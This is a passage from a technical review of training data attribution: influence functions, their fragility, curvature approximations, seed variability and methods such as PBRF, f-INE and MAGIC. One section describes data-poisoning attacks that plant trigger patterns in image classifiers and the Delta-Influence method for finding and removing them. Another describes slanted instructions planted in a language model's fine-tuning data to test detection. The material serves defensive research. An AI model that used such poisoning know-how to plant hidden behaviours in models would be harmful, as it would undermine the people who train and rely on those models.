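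Removing the damping does not give the right answer either, because real training stops after a limited number of steps. Suppose point B is removed and gradient descent continues from the trained parameters for 100,000 steps of size 0.1. Along B's direction, this moves the parameters only about 1% of the way to the new minimum. An influence estimate with a damping of 0.0001 would give nearly the same result. The best damping therefore depends on how long training lasts. Retraining from scratch adds a further difference because it starts from different parameters.

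Exact zeros also cause a numerical problem, because rounding errors can turn a curvature of zero into a tiny positive number whose reciprocal dominates the inverse. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) avoids this with a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out directions of zero curvature. It also sets the damping equal to the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that many training runs include. That penalty adds real curvature in every direction, so the calculation should include this much damping anyway.

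### The evidence for fragility

Koh and Liang's encouraging result for a convolutional network came from a model with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested the method on a wider range of networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020; Fan and colleagues cite the 2021 conference version). They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they removed influential training points one at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the existing parameters. They compared the actual changes with the estimates by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and about 0 when they are unrelated.

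For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The Hessian had no inverse without weight decay, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001, and the predicted parameter changes were far from the actual ones. Both results fit the flat-direction explanation, since weight decay raises the curvature in every direction. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Basu and colleagues used an exact Hessian, so approximate inversion can't explain these errors.

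For larger networks, they compared the rankings of the 40 training images with the highest scores. The correlations below are for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
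| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The deepest network did worst with weight decay on both datasets. But VGG13 and ResNet-18 did better on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, so the benefit of weight decay found on Iris does not always hold. The correlation also depended on the test image. For ResNet-50, it fell to 0.09 on a CIFAR-10 image of median loss. For the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. In that network, it was also much lower for training images with modest scores than for those with the highest scores.

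On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried, but the retraining results used for comparison were also unreliable. When they trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. That change can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million.

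Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) dispute part of this in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. Basu and colleagues had reported no such tests. They had also linked the errors in deeper networks to rising curvature in the steepest direction. Epifano and colleagues saw the same rise without a loss of accuracy, which counts against that explanation.

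However, their version of the test was easier, because they used only the last layer, where the loss is convex, for both gradients and fine-tuning. Accuracy still fell sharply in larger networks in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as it had in the earlier ones, so the dispute is mainly about small networks.

Epifano and colleagues also criticise the use of rank correlation, showing two cases where it is about 0.85. In one, the estimates closely follow the actual changes once rescaled, while in the other they differ substantially. A high rank correlation is thus weak support for a deletion update, which needs the right size of change as well as the right order. Epifano and colleagues also question starting retraining from the trained parameters. On MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during such retraining, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum.

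### Five reasons for the gap

Bae and colleagues accept that the estimates fail to match retraining, but argue that influence functions estimate something else. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.999 for logistic regression but 0.03 for a network with two hidden layers. They trace the mismatch to five sources.

The first reason is the warm-start gap. An influence function describes how the current minimum moves, so it approximates retraining from the trained parameters (a warm start), but unlearning uses retraining from scratch (a cold start) as its reference. When a network has many minima, the two can reach different ones.

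A linear model with two parameters shows how far an influence estimate can be from the result of retraining. The training data are the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at the parameters (1, 1), which fit both points exactly. If the second point is deleted, retraining from (0, 0), a cold start, gives (1, 0), which predicts 0 for the deleted input. Retraining from (1, 1), a warm start, leaves the parameters unchanged because the remaining point already has zero loss, so the model still predicts 1. The influence function also gives an effect of zero, since the deleted point has zero gradient at (1, 1), so it matches the warm start exactly but misses the whole effect of the cold start.

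The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalises movement away from the trained parameters. The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped before reaching a minimum. Further training then changes the model even if no points are removed, as on ImageNet, and the influence function leaves this change out. Bae and colleagues regard the omission as an advantage, because the change is unrelated to the deleted point.

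The last two sources are errors in the ordinary sense. Linearization error comes from approximating the parameters' curved path with a straight line. Solver error comes from inverting the Hessian only approximately.

Bae and colleagues then define a target that includes the first three gaps. If $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ is a model's prediction, removing $z$ leads to

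$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big)-\frac{1}{N}L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

$D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far a prediction has moved from the trained model's prediction. For the usual losses, this first term amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term raises the loss on the removed point, and the third is the damping penalty. Without the second term the model would not change, so all of the movement comes from the removal. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight data for steering language models, still interprets its scores this way.

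To test the idea, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from models for tasks that included regression, image classification and language modelling. The first three gaps were the largest in every task, and for most networks linearization and solver error were at least ten times smaller. For five types of network on MNIST, the estimates had a rank correlation of between −0.08 and 0.12 with cold-start retraining, but between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. This test was harder than that of Basu and colleagues, who chose influential points, because random points have smaller effects that variation between training runs can easily hide.

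The PBRF is more useful for ranking than for deletion. A search for mislabelled examples needs to put the right ones near the top of a list, and Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can find such examples. If every score is too small by the same factor, the order doesn't change. A deletion update depends on the size and direction of the change and is meant to produce the cold-start model, so the warm-start and proximity gaps are errors in the result. In the two-point example, the update would leave the model with everything it had learned from the deleted point. The linearization error and the warm-start gap also grew as Bae and colleagues removed more data, and deletion requests often cover many examples.

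### Choosing the counterfactual

Any statement about influence compares the actual model with an imagined one, the counterfactual. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that defining the counterfactual takes three choices: which behaviour to measure, how to change the data, and how the model responds to the change. Two methods that make different choices can disagree even if both are exact.

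They tested this with logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, where they could compute the alternatives accurately. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Removing an example and giving it a tiny extra weight produced almost the same ranking (0.980), but agreement fell to 0.771 when the extra weight was ten thousand times as large. Replacing the loss on the test image with the raw score for its class gave an agreement of 0.408. The choice of response made the biggest difference, with a single gradient step and re-optimization using the inverse Hessian giving nearly unrelated rankings (0.043).

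The single step leaves out the inverse Hessian, so this low figure shows how much the curvature correction matters even in a convex model. Gradient-based shortcuts and influence functions therefore measure different things, and differ in more than the compute they need. When Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison of removal and extra weight on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, agreement was close to zero at every weight they tried.

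In unlearning, the change is removal and the response is retraining from scratch. A method that assumes a small reweighting and a warm start therefore estimates something different, and more accurate computation can't fix that. When the aim is to find harmful data, researchers must still choose which model behaviour to measure. In one experiment, Li, Zhao and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 training set with a fifth of its labels wrong and removed the 10% of examples that each method ranked as most harmful. With TracIn, which adds up products of gradients over saved stages of training, retraining after the removal raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points when influence was measured on the correct class's raw score, but by only 1.06 points when it was measured on the loss. The best measure was different for an inverse-Hessian method.

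Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, examined what the highest-scoring training examples for a language model contain. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without any sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or the mention of two related entities. They kept the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect one, then checked whether the top ten had the property.

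In the largest models, up to 86% of the top ten had the property for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the best figures were 35% with one training corpus and 26% with the other. Ordinary keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only one entity may well help the model, since removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3 or 4 percentage points. The low hit rate is therefore partly due to the property being too narrow, and only partly due to errors in the scores. Someone who deletes the obvious sentences about a fact may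 also leave most of its support in the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed, so their percentages could change in another run.

### Better curvature from a single run

Technical repairs can reduce the error in influence estimates, but they don't change what is being estimated. The simplest repair is damping. Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping reduces solver error, because the equations become easier to solve, and linearization error, because the model stays closer to where it started, but it widens the proximity gap. Comparisons between methods can be misleading if the damping differs. Koh and Liang had reported that one iterative solver, LiSSA, was more accurate than another, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping strength for each solver.

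Other researchers replace the Hessian with something easier to invert. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) separates this replacement into steps, each of which discards some information. The first step uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the network itself. This matrix has no negative curvature, so with damping it is always invertible. The next step treats each layer separately by setting the curvature between layers to zero.

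Even a single layer's block of the matrix is too large, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and its block has a trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the block with two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. This assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent, which is false if, for instance, data points that activate the layer strongly also have large errors.

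K-FAC then estimates the curvature along a given direction by multiplying one number from each matrix, but the product generally differs from the true value. In a flat direction, this error can change the influence score substantially. If the true curvature is 0.0001 and the product is 0.001, the undamped score is ten times too small. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues used for large language models, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of them from the data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that the resulting matrix is provably at least as close to the Gauss-Newton block as K-FAC's. However, EK-FAC does not correct K-FAC's directions if they are wrong.

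Hong and colleagues tested the steps on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. More accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong curvature values caused most of the error. The result may not carry over to much larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that scores without curvature correction were the weakest, and K-FAC was the most consistent of their three methods. However, going from K-FAC to EK-FAC brought no clear improvement.

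An iterative solver doesn't need K-FAC's assumptions, but it can take thousands of steps because it moves slowly in flat directions. For point B, with damping of 0.00001 and a solver step size of about 1, the solver has gone about 1% of the way after 1,000 steps, and B's score is 0.10 instead of 9.1. B would have the same score with damping of 0.001, so stopping the solver there unintentionally adds damping.

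*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in an algorithm called ASTRA. It uses EK-FAC to rescale each direction, which greatly speeds up the flat ones, and then corrects EK-FAC's answer over a few hundred iterations. The paper measures accuracy by the rank correlation between predictions and the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. ASTRA reached about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores from several trained models often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network, averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

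These figures are much better than the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found for single random examples. The tests aren't equivalent, since retraining on a subset removes many points at once and produces larger effects. Still, the better figures are evidence that some of the apparent fragility came from poor inversion. Wang and colleagues also split the solution into parts by curvature and found that the flat parts were essential for good estimates. Heavy damping may stabilize a calculation, but it suppresses information needed for accurate estimates.

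The choice of data for the Hessian is another source of error. Computing the full Hessian requires every training example, so many implementations use a small random sample, and the result varies with the sample. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, choose representative examples instead. Their best sampler draws the same number of examples from each class, favouring those for which the model gives that class a high probability. Other samplers group examples by their internal features and draw from each group.

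They tested the samplers by using influence functions to remove one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a VGG11 network. Their score is high when the model fails on the removed class and still classifies the rest correctly. With the standard influence function, the score rose from 0.869 with random sampling to 0.881 with the class-based sampler, a gain about as large as the standard deviation between runs (0.012). With a second-order version, which was less stable, the score rose from 0.839 to 0.897 and the standard deviation fell from 0.052 to 0.021. The class-based sampler also matched random sampling's best result with 900 examples instead of 1,300.

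So better sampling reduces the compute needed and makes the calculation more consistent. Koh, Lyu and colleagues did not retrain a model for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the updated model is closer to a retrained one. They also tested only class removal, not random deletion.

### Using changes in scores to find poisoned data

Even imperfect influence scores can be useful if their errors partly cancel. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some training examples to make a model malfunction. In a typical attack, the attacker adds a faint pattern to images of one class and labels them as another. The trained model then misclassifies any image with the pattern but otherwise works normally.

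The method starts from a single misclassified test image. It computes every training image's influence on that image, then gives the test image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and computes the influence again. For poisoned training images the score falls consistently, because the change breaks the link between the pattern and the attacker's label. The scores of clean images show no clear trend. The method repeats this with many transformations and flags training images whose score falls sharply in nearly all of them. This probably also avoids flagging some clean images with unreliable scores, because an inflated score may change a lot but should rise under some transformations and fall under others.

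Li, Li and colleagues compared Delta-Influence with plain EK-FAC scores, on which it builds. In one attack on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. Both methods found all of them, but only 2.9% of the images that EK-FAC flagged were poisoned, compared with 13.3% for Delta-Influence. So EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 images, about a third of the training set, and Delta-Influence flagged fewer than 4,000. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset for Delta-Influence, and in three for EK-FAC.

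In the Witches' Brew attack, Delta-Influence flagged only 19.4% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, yet retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack's success rate at 100%. The attack depended on a small part of the poisoned data, which Delta-Influence had found.

Delta-Influence uses influence only to choose the forget set, and another method has to unlearn it. Retraining and fine-tuning removed the attacks and largely preserved accuracy, even though most of the flagged images were clean. SCRUB, which uses gradient ascent, and SSD, which weakens selected parameters, also removed the attacks, but they lost accuracy because they also targeted the clean images.

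## Why does a point's score change from one training run to the next?

Two training runs on the same dataset give different models, and a training point's influence score usually differs between them. The estimator may be noisy, for example because it computes the curvature from a random sample of the data. Or both scores may be accurate, because removing the point has a different effect in each run.

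The removal effect itself can vary with the order of the training examples, as a tiny model shows. The model is one number that starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's label. Example A has the label 2 and example B has the label 0. If A comes first, the model moves to 1 and then back to 0.5. If B comes first, the model stays at 0 and then moves to 1. Without A, it stays at 0. The removal effect of A is therefore −0.5 when A comes first and −1 when B does, so even a perfect estimator would give A a different score in each run.

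A better estimator can remove the noise in a point's score but not the variation in the point's effect, so it matters how much of the disagreement between runs comes from each.

### How well scores agree between runs

K and Søgaard (2021) ran an early test of this in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST images, and As from Bs, using about 800 CoMNIST images. They changed one factor between runs, either the initial parameters, the order of the data, or the batch size (the number of examples per training step). After each run, they scored every training image's influence on 200 test images. The table gives the average rank correlation between two runs' scores on MNIST.

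| Score | New initialization | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual removal effect | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, every step | 0.69 | 0.43 | – |
| TracIn, saved stages | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient product | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gradient angle | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The step-by-step version of TracIn credits each example with the change in test loss at the moment the model trains on it. The representer point method compares the features in the network's last hidden layer, and the last two methods compare the gradients of the training and test images.

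For the top row, K and Søgaard measured the effect of removing each image instead of estimating it. They retrained the network without that image, from the same initial parameters, and recorded the change in test loss. The correlations in that row are close to zero, so the removal effects themselves changed from run to run. They concluded that leave-one-out retraining cannot serve as a gold standard for deep networks.

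The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The networks got 95% to 100% of their test images right, and a thousand pictures of two digits include many substitutes for any one of them, so removing an image must usually have had a tiny effect. K and Søgaard also inverted the exact Hessian and found that small changes in damping altered the influence-function scores a lot, as one would expect where the loss is nearly flat. The highest scores were somewhat more stable than the rest. Of the images in the top tenth by influence function in one run, 26% were also in the top tenth after a new initialization, compared with 10% by chance.

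A score can be stable from run to run and still be a poor measure of influence. Representer points and the two gradient comparisons were among the most stable methods, but they were the worst at finding poisoned training data in K and Søgaard's tests. Two pictures of the same letter may have similar gradients in every run, whether or not the model relies on one to classify the other.

More recent results are mixed. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables and learn from synthetic tasks. Influence scores for single tasks had a stability of 0.85 across checkpoints and seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). Adding up the scores of all tasks from the same generating mechanism raised the stability to 0.91, perhaps because similar tasks can swap places in a ranking without changing their group's total. These figures are close to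 the correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between runs in the study of bad career advice.

Online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, looks much less stable. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) compares two scores over three runs with identical settings. One score uses the direction of an attempt's gradient, and the other uses only its size. The size score beat chance in the first run, the direction score did in the second, and both did in the third. But when the direction score was tested again on new text from the second run's saved model, it fell from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance, and its margin of error included chance. The model had not been retrained, so that reversal was noise in the measurement.

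### Why weak influence is hard to measure

Suppose the loss on a test example varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and removing a certain training point raises the average loss by 1. With $n$ runs that include the point and $n$ that don't, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. The effect equals two standard errors when $n$ is 8. If the effect is only 0.1, $n$ must be 800, because the required number of runs grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect. Even with those 1,600 runs in total, the measured difference has only about a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors, because noise lowers it as often as it raises it.

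Using the same seed with and without the point can make the score less noisy, because variation that the two runs share cancels out. If their losses have a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs of runs give as precise an estimate as 800 pairs with independent seeds. But the correlation may be much lower. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* points out that deleting one example can shift later ones into different batches, and that chaotic training can turn a tiny change into a completely different final model.

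The same paper disputes the view that influence methods simply fail at predicting the removal of single points. For individual runs, predicted and actual outcomes had a correlation near zero. After averaging over seeds, the two clearly correlated. The estimates contained real information about the average effect, and comparing single runs had hidden it. (These predictions came from differentiating through the training steps, not from the influence function.)

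Noise also matters when researchers remove many points at once. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured this noise by training a small ResNet 40 times on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10. If $F(S)$ is the average output of models trained on subset $S$, a single run gives $F(S)+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is training noise. The ratio $\lambda$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$ divided by the variance of $F(S)$ between subsets. For the median test image, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so the seed affected the output considerably more than the choice of half did.

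For two language tasks, $\lambda$ was only 0.19 and 0.39. Those runs fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 from fixed pretrained parameters, which probably explains much of the difference from CIFAR-10, where every run started from scratch.

A prediction that has a correlation of $\rho$ with $F(S)$ will have a lower correlation with the average of $R$ actual runs:

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

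At the CIFAR-10 noise level, even a perfect prediction of $F(S)$ would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with single runs and 0.77 with averages of five. A low correlation in a published test may therefore reflect noise from retraining as much as errors in the estimates. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from repeated runs on the same subset and subtracting it. Two runs per subset are enough, and the method reproduced the usual five-run result with two to five times fewer retrainings. The correction makes the test fairer but does not change the influence scores.

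### Influence on a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* redefines influence to account for training randomness. It treats each run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. It then defines a point's influence as the difference between the distributions of some output, such as the loss on a test example, when training with and without that point.

Most earlier work in effect measures that difference by comparing the means, but a point can matter without changing the mean. Suppose every run gives a loss of 1 with the point, while without it half the runs give 0 and half give 2. The mean is 1 in both cases, but the variance is 0 with the point and 1 without it. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, also reflects this change. In a small regression experiment in the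 paper, the point with the largest effect on the mean was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

To estimate the distribution without a point, the method takes several trained models and shifts each one by the estimated effect of removal in its own run. Let $r_t$ be the estimated displacement of the parameters after step $t$. Then

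$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta}{B}\,\delta_t\, g_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ the batch size, $H_t$ the Hessian of the current batch and $g_t$ the gradient of the point. The number $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains the point and 0 otherwise. Each step carries the earlier displacement through the current curvature and adds a new one if the point is present. In the opening example with A first, leaving out A displaces the model by −1 at the first step, and the second step halves that to −0.5.

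Repeating this calculation for every point takes a lot of computation, but a theorem in the paper provides a shortcut. If the step sizes shrink suitably and training settles at a local minimum, $r_t$ approaches the influence function at that minimum, apart from a possible component in flat directions. The theorem has some further technical conditions, but the loss need not be convex. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, $r_t$ and the influence function had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Someone with ten trained models could apply an influence function to each and treat the results as ten approximate samples of the retrained model.

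However, the theorem is about small changes in a point's weight. In the earlier example with two parameters, cutting the second point's weight by 99% slows training, but the model still ends at (1, 1). The result changes only if the point is removed altogether. The influence function does not capture that change, no matter how many runs it is averaged over.

Averaging did help in a more practical test. The researchers trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and removed the 5,000 images estimated to be most harmful. They chose the images using either one model's scores, in which case they retrained that model with the same seed, or the average scores over ten models. Both methods raised test accuracy, but the mean gain was larger with the ten-model scores. If each seed's scores had captured that run's own removal effects well, they should have produced the larger gain.

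### Scoring a point by how easily runs can be told apart

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example of two training points that have the same average effect on accuracy. Removing one raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, and removing the other raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average doesn't settle which point matters more, because that depends on how many models will be trained. Someone who plans to retrain once would do better to remove the first point, while someone who plans to train many models and keep the best would remove the second.

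Their answer is to ask how easily a statistical test can tell runs with the point from runs without it, given an output such as the test loss. The test can make two kinds of error. Let $\alpha$ be the share of runs with the point that it wrongly classifies as lacking it, and $\beta$ the share of runs without the point that it misses. The smallest achievable $\beta$ for every value of $\alpha$ gives a curve, which is the $f$ in the method's name. When the curve is the same as for two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres $\mu$ apart, a single number describes it:

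$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. If both error rates are 16%, $\mu$ is about 2. If the test does no better than guessing, $\mu$ is 0. The sign of $\mu$ gives the direction of the effect.

In the illustration with a standard deviation of 1, the strong point has $\mu=1$ and the weak one has $\mu=0.1$. A test that wrongly flags 5% of the runs trained with the weak point would correctly flag only about 6% of the runs trained without it.

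Panda and colleagues justify the bell curves with a result from differential privacy, which bounds how much a computation can reveal about any one record. Training consists of many small updates, and under suitable conditions the curve for a long series of such updates approaches the curve for two bell curves. They also show that $k$ updates, each with an influence of $\mu$, have a combined influence of at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$.

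Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so f-INE collects its numbers during training. After every epoch it goes through these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of other examples and add the point to it. Multiply each example's gradient by the gradient of the test example and record the average.
2. Draw another random batch without the point and record the same average.
3. Subtract the corresponding numbers from an auxiliary model, trained alongside on the same data from a different random start, to reduce trends that both models share.

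The procedure produces two lists of values, one with the point and one without. The algorithm then tries every threshold between the lowest and highest values, computes $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\mu$ for each, and keeps the $\mu$ with the largest magnitude. Panda and colleagues describe this as a single training run, although the auxiliary model requires a second.

This procedure assumes that steps within one run can stand in for separate runs, which is doubtful for two reasons. First, both lists come from a model that trained on the point, so neither describes a model that never saw it. If the model has memorized the point, its gradient late in training is close to zero. Adding it to a batch then changes almost nothing, even if retraining without it would change the prediction completely. Second, the values in a list share one initialization and one training history. If half of all runs ended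 with a low test loss and half with a high one, but the loss hardly varied within a run, the steps of one run would greatly understate the noise. Subtracting the auxiliary model's values may remove a common trend, but it can't measure the variation between runs.

Choosing the largest $\mu$ can also select a difference that arose by chance. Suppose each list has 100 values, with one value above a threshold in the first list and four above it in the second. The formula gives a $\mu$ of about 0.58 at that threshold, but a split like this often occurs even when both lists come from the same distribution.

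In their MNIST consistency test, Panda and colleagues trained a small network with two data orders that differed only in which of the first two images labelled 1 came first. Influence functions, TRAK (a method based on compressed gradients) and TracIn gave one of these images a high score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. f-INE's scores were mostly consistent, and the sets of images it selected overlapped more across several seeds than the other methods' sets did. But Panda and colleagues didn't retrain without the image, so its removal effect may really have depended on the order, as A's does in the opening example.

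In a larger experiment, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on a dataset to which they had added instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden or on abortion. They trained with three seeds and collected gradients at 100 checkpoints per run. They then compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities. For each training example, they calculated the coefficient of variation of its score across the seeds, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. It was on average 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

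The ratio becomes very large when a score's mean is near zero, which can easily happen when the score averages positive and negative similarities. It happens less easily with f-INE, which keeps the most extreme value it finds. Adding the same large constant to every LESS score would also lower the ratio without making the ranking more stable. The 64% may therefore exaggerate the gain. The detection results are better evidence that the scores are useful. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted Biden instructions, compared with 44% for the top fifth of the LESS ranking.

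### Fixing the randomness

If the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice are fixed, training is a deterministic function that maps a weight for each example to a model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of this function. The paper splits the error of any prediction into a part that a better method could reduce and a part that comes from training randomness, which is zero when the randomness is fixed. *MAGIC* predicts how one specific model would have turned out with different data, whereas most earlier methods predict the average over new runs.

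The calculation trains the model, saving some of its intermediate states, and then works backwards from the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final parameters. At each earlier step, it reloads the parameters and the batch, computes how each example's weight affected the loss through that step, and passes the remaining gradient back to the previous step. Adding up each example's contributions across steps gives the metagradient, which has one entry per training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training examples. The prediction is minus the sum of the subset's entries.

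For the model with examples A and B, the entry for A is 0.5 when A comes first and 1 when it comes second. The predicted effects of removing A are therefore −0.5 and −1, which are exactly right.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained a small ResNet with the same seed. The test losses their method predicted had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses also matched the actual losses in size, which a deletion update requires. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the method is a linear approximation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which try to predict the behavior of the average model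 rather than the outcome of one seed.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not change the gradient wildly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom adjusted theirs, and as another workaround they suggest starting the attribution after a few hundred training steps, though the scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

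*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors of related methods that follow a training run step by step. Deng and colleagues measured the actual effect of leaving an example out of one update while keeping everything else the same. The methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most modern models train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step and also uses earlier gradients. For GPT-2, assuming the correct optimizer raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in training. For a small MNIST network, the correlation fell from 0.79 at the lowest learning rate to 0.21 at a rate one hundred times higher. Differences in hardware and rounding, which no method can remove,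 had relatively small effects.

MAGIC had serious problems with long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and checked MAGIC's scores by retraining. In a model with 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, which is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the metagradient produced finite scores, but their correlation with the retraining results was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance.

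The scores were accurate over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained it for another 100 steps, and computed scores for only those steps. The median correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 in all four stretches. With the smaller model, the correlation was −0.08 over a stretch of 400 steps, although the batch size had also changed.

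They then compared the scores of the same blocks of text between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rank correlations lay between −0.01 and 0.09. The scores predict retraining well within a run but not in the next one, which is the clearest evidence so far that removal effects themselves can differ between runs. The evidence covers short stretches of training, where a block's effect may depend heavily on when the model sees it, and effects over a whole run could be more stable.

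Scores were more consistent from run to run for kinds of text than for single blocks. Across runs, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. After removing all the worked examples for eight epochs, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same amount of random data.

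### What averaging costs

Averaging a point's scores over several models reduces the noise and brings the result closer to the point's average effect. K and Søgaard proposed this in 2021 and found that it made all the methods they tested more stable. With averaging, TracIn was best at detecting poisoned data on both of their datasets. The other methods did well on one dataset and failed on the other.

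Vary and colleagues give an approximate formula for the gain. If $c$ is the variance of the noise in a method's predictions divided by the variance of the signal, averaging over $E$ models gives a correlation of

$$\rho_E\approx\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/E}},$$

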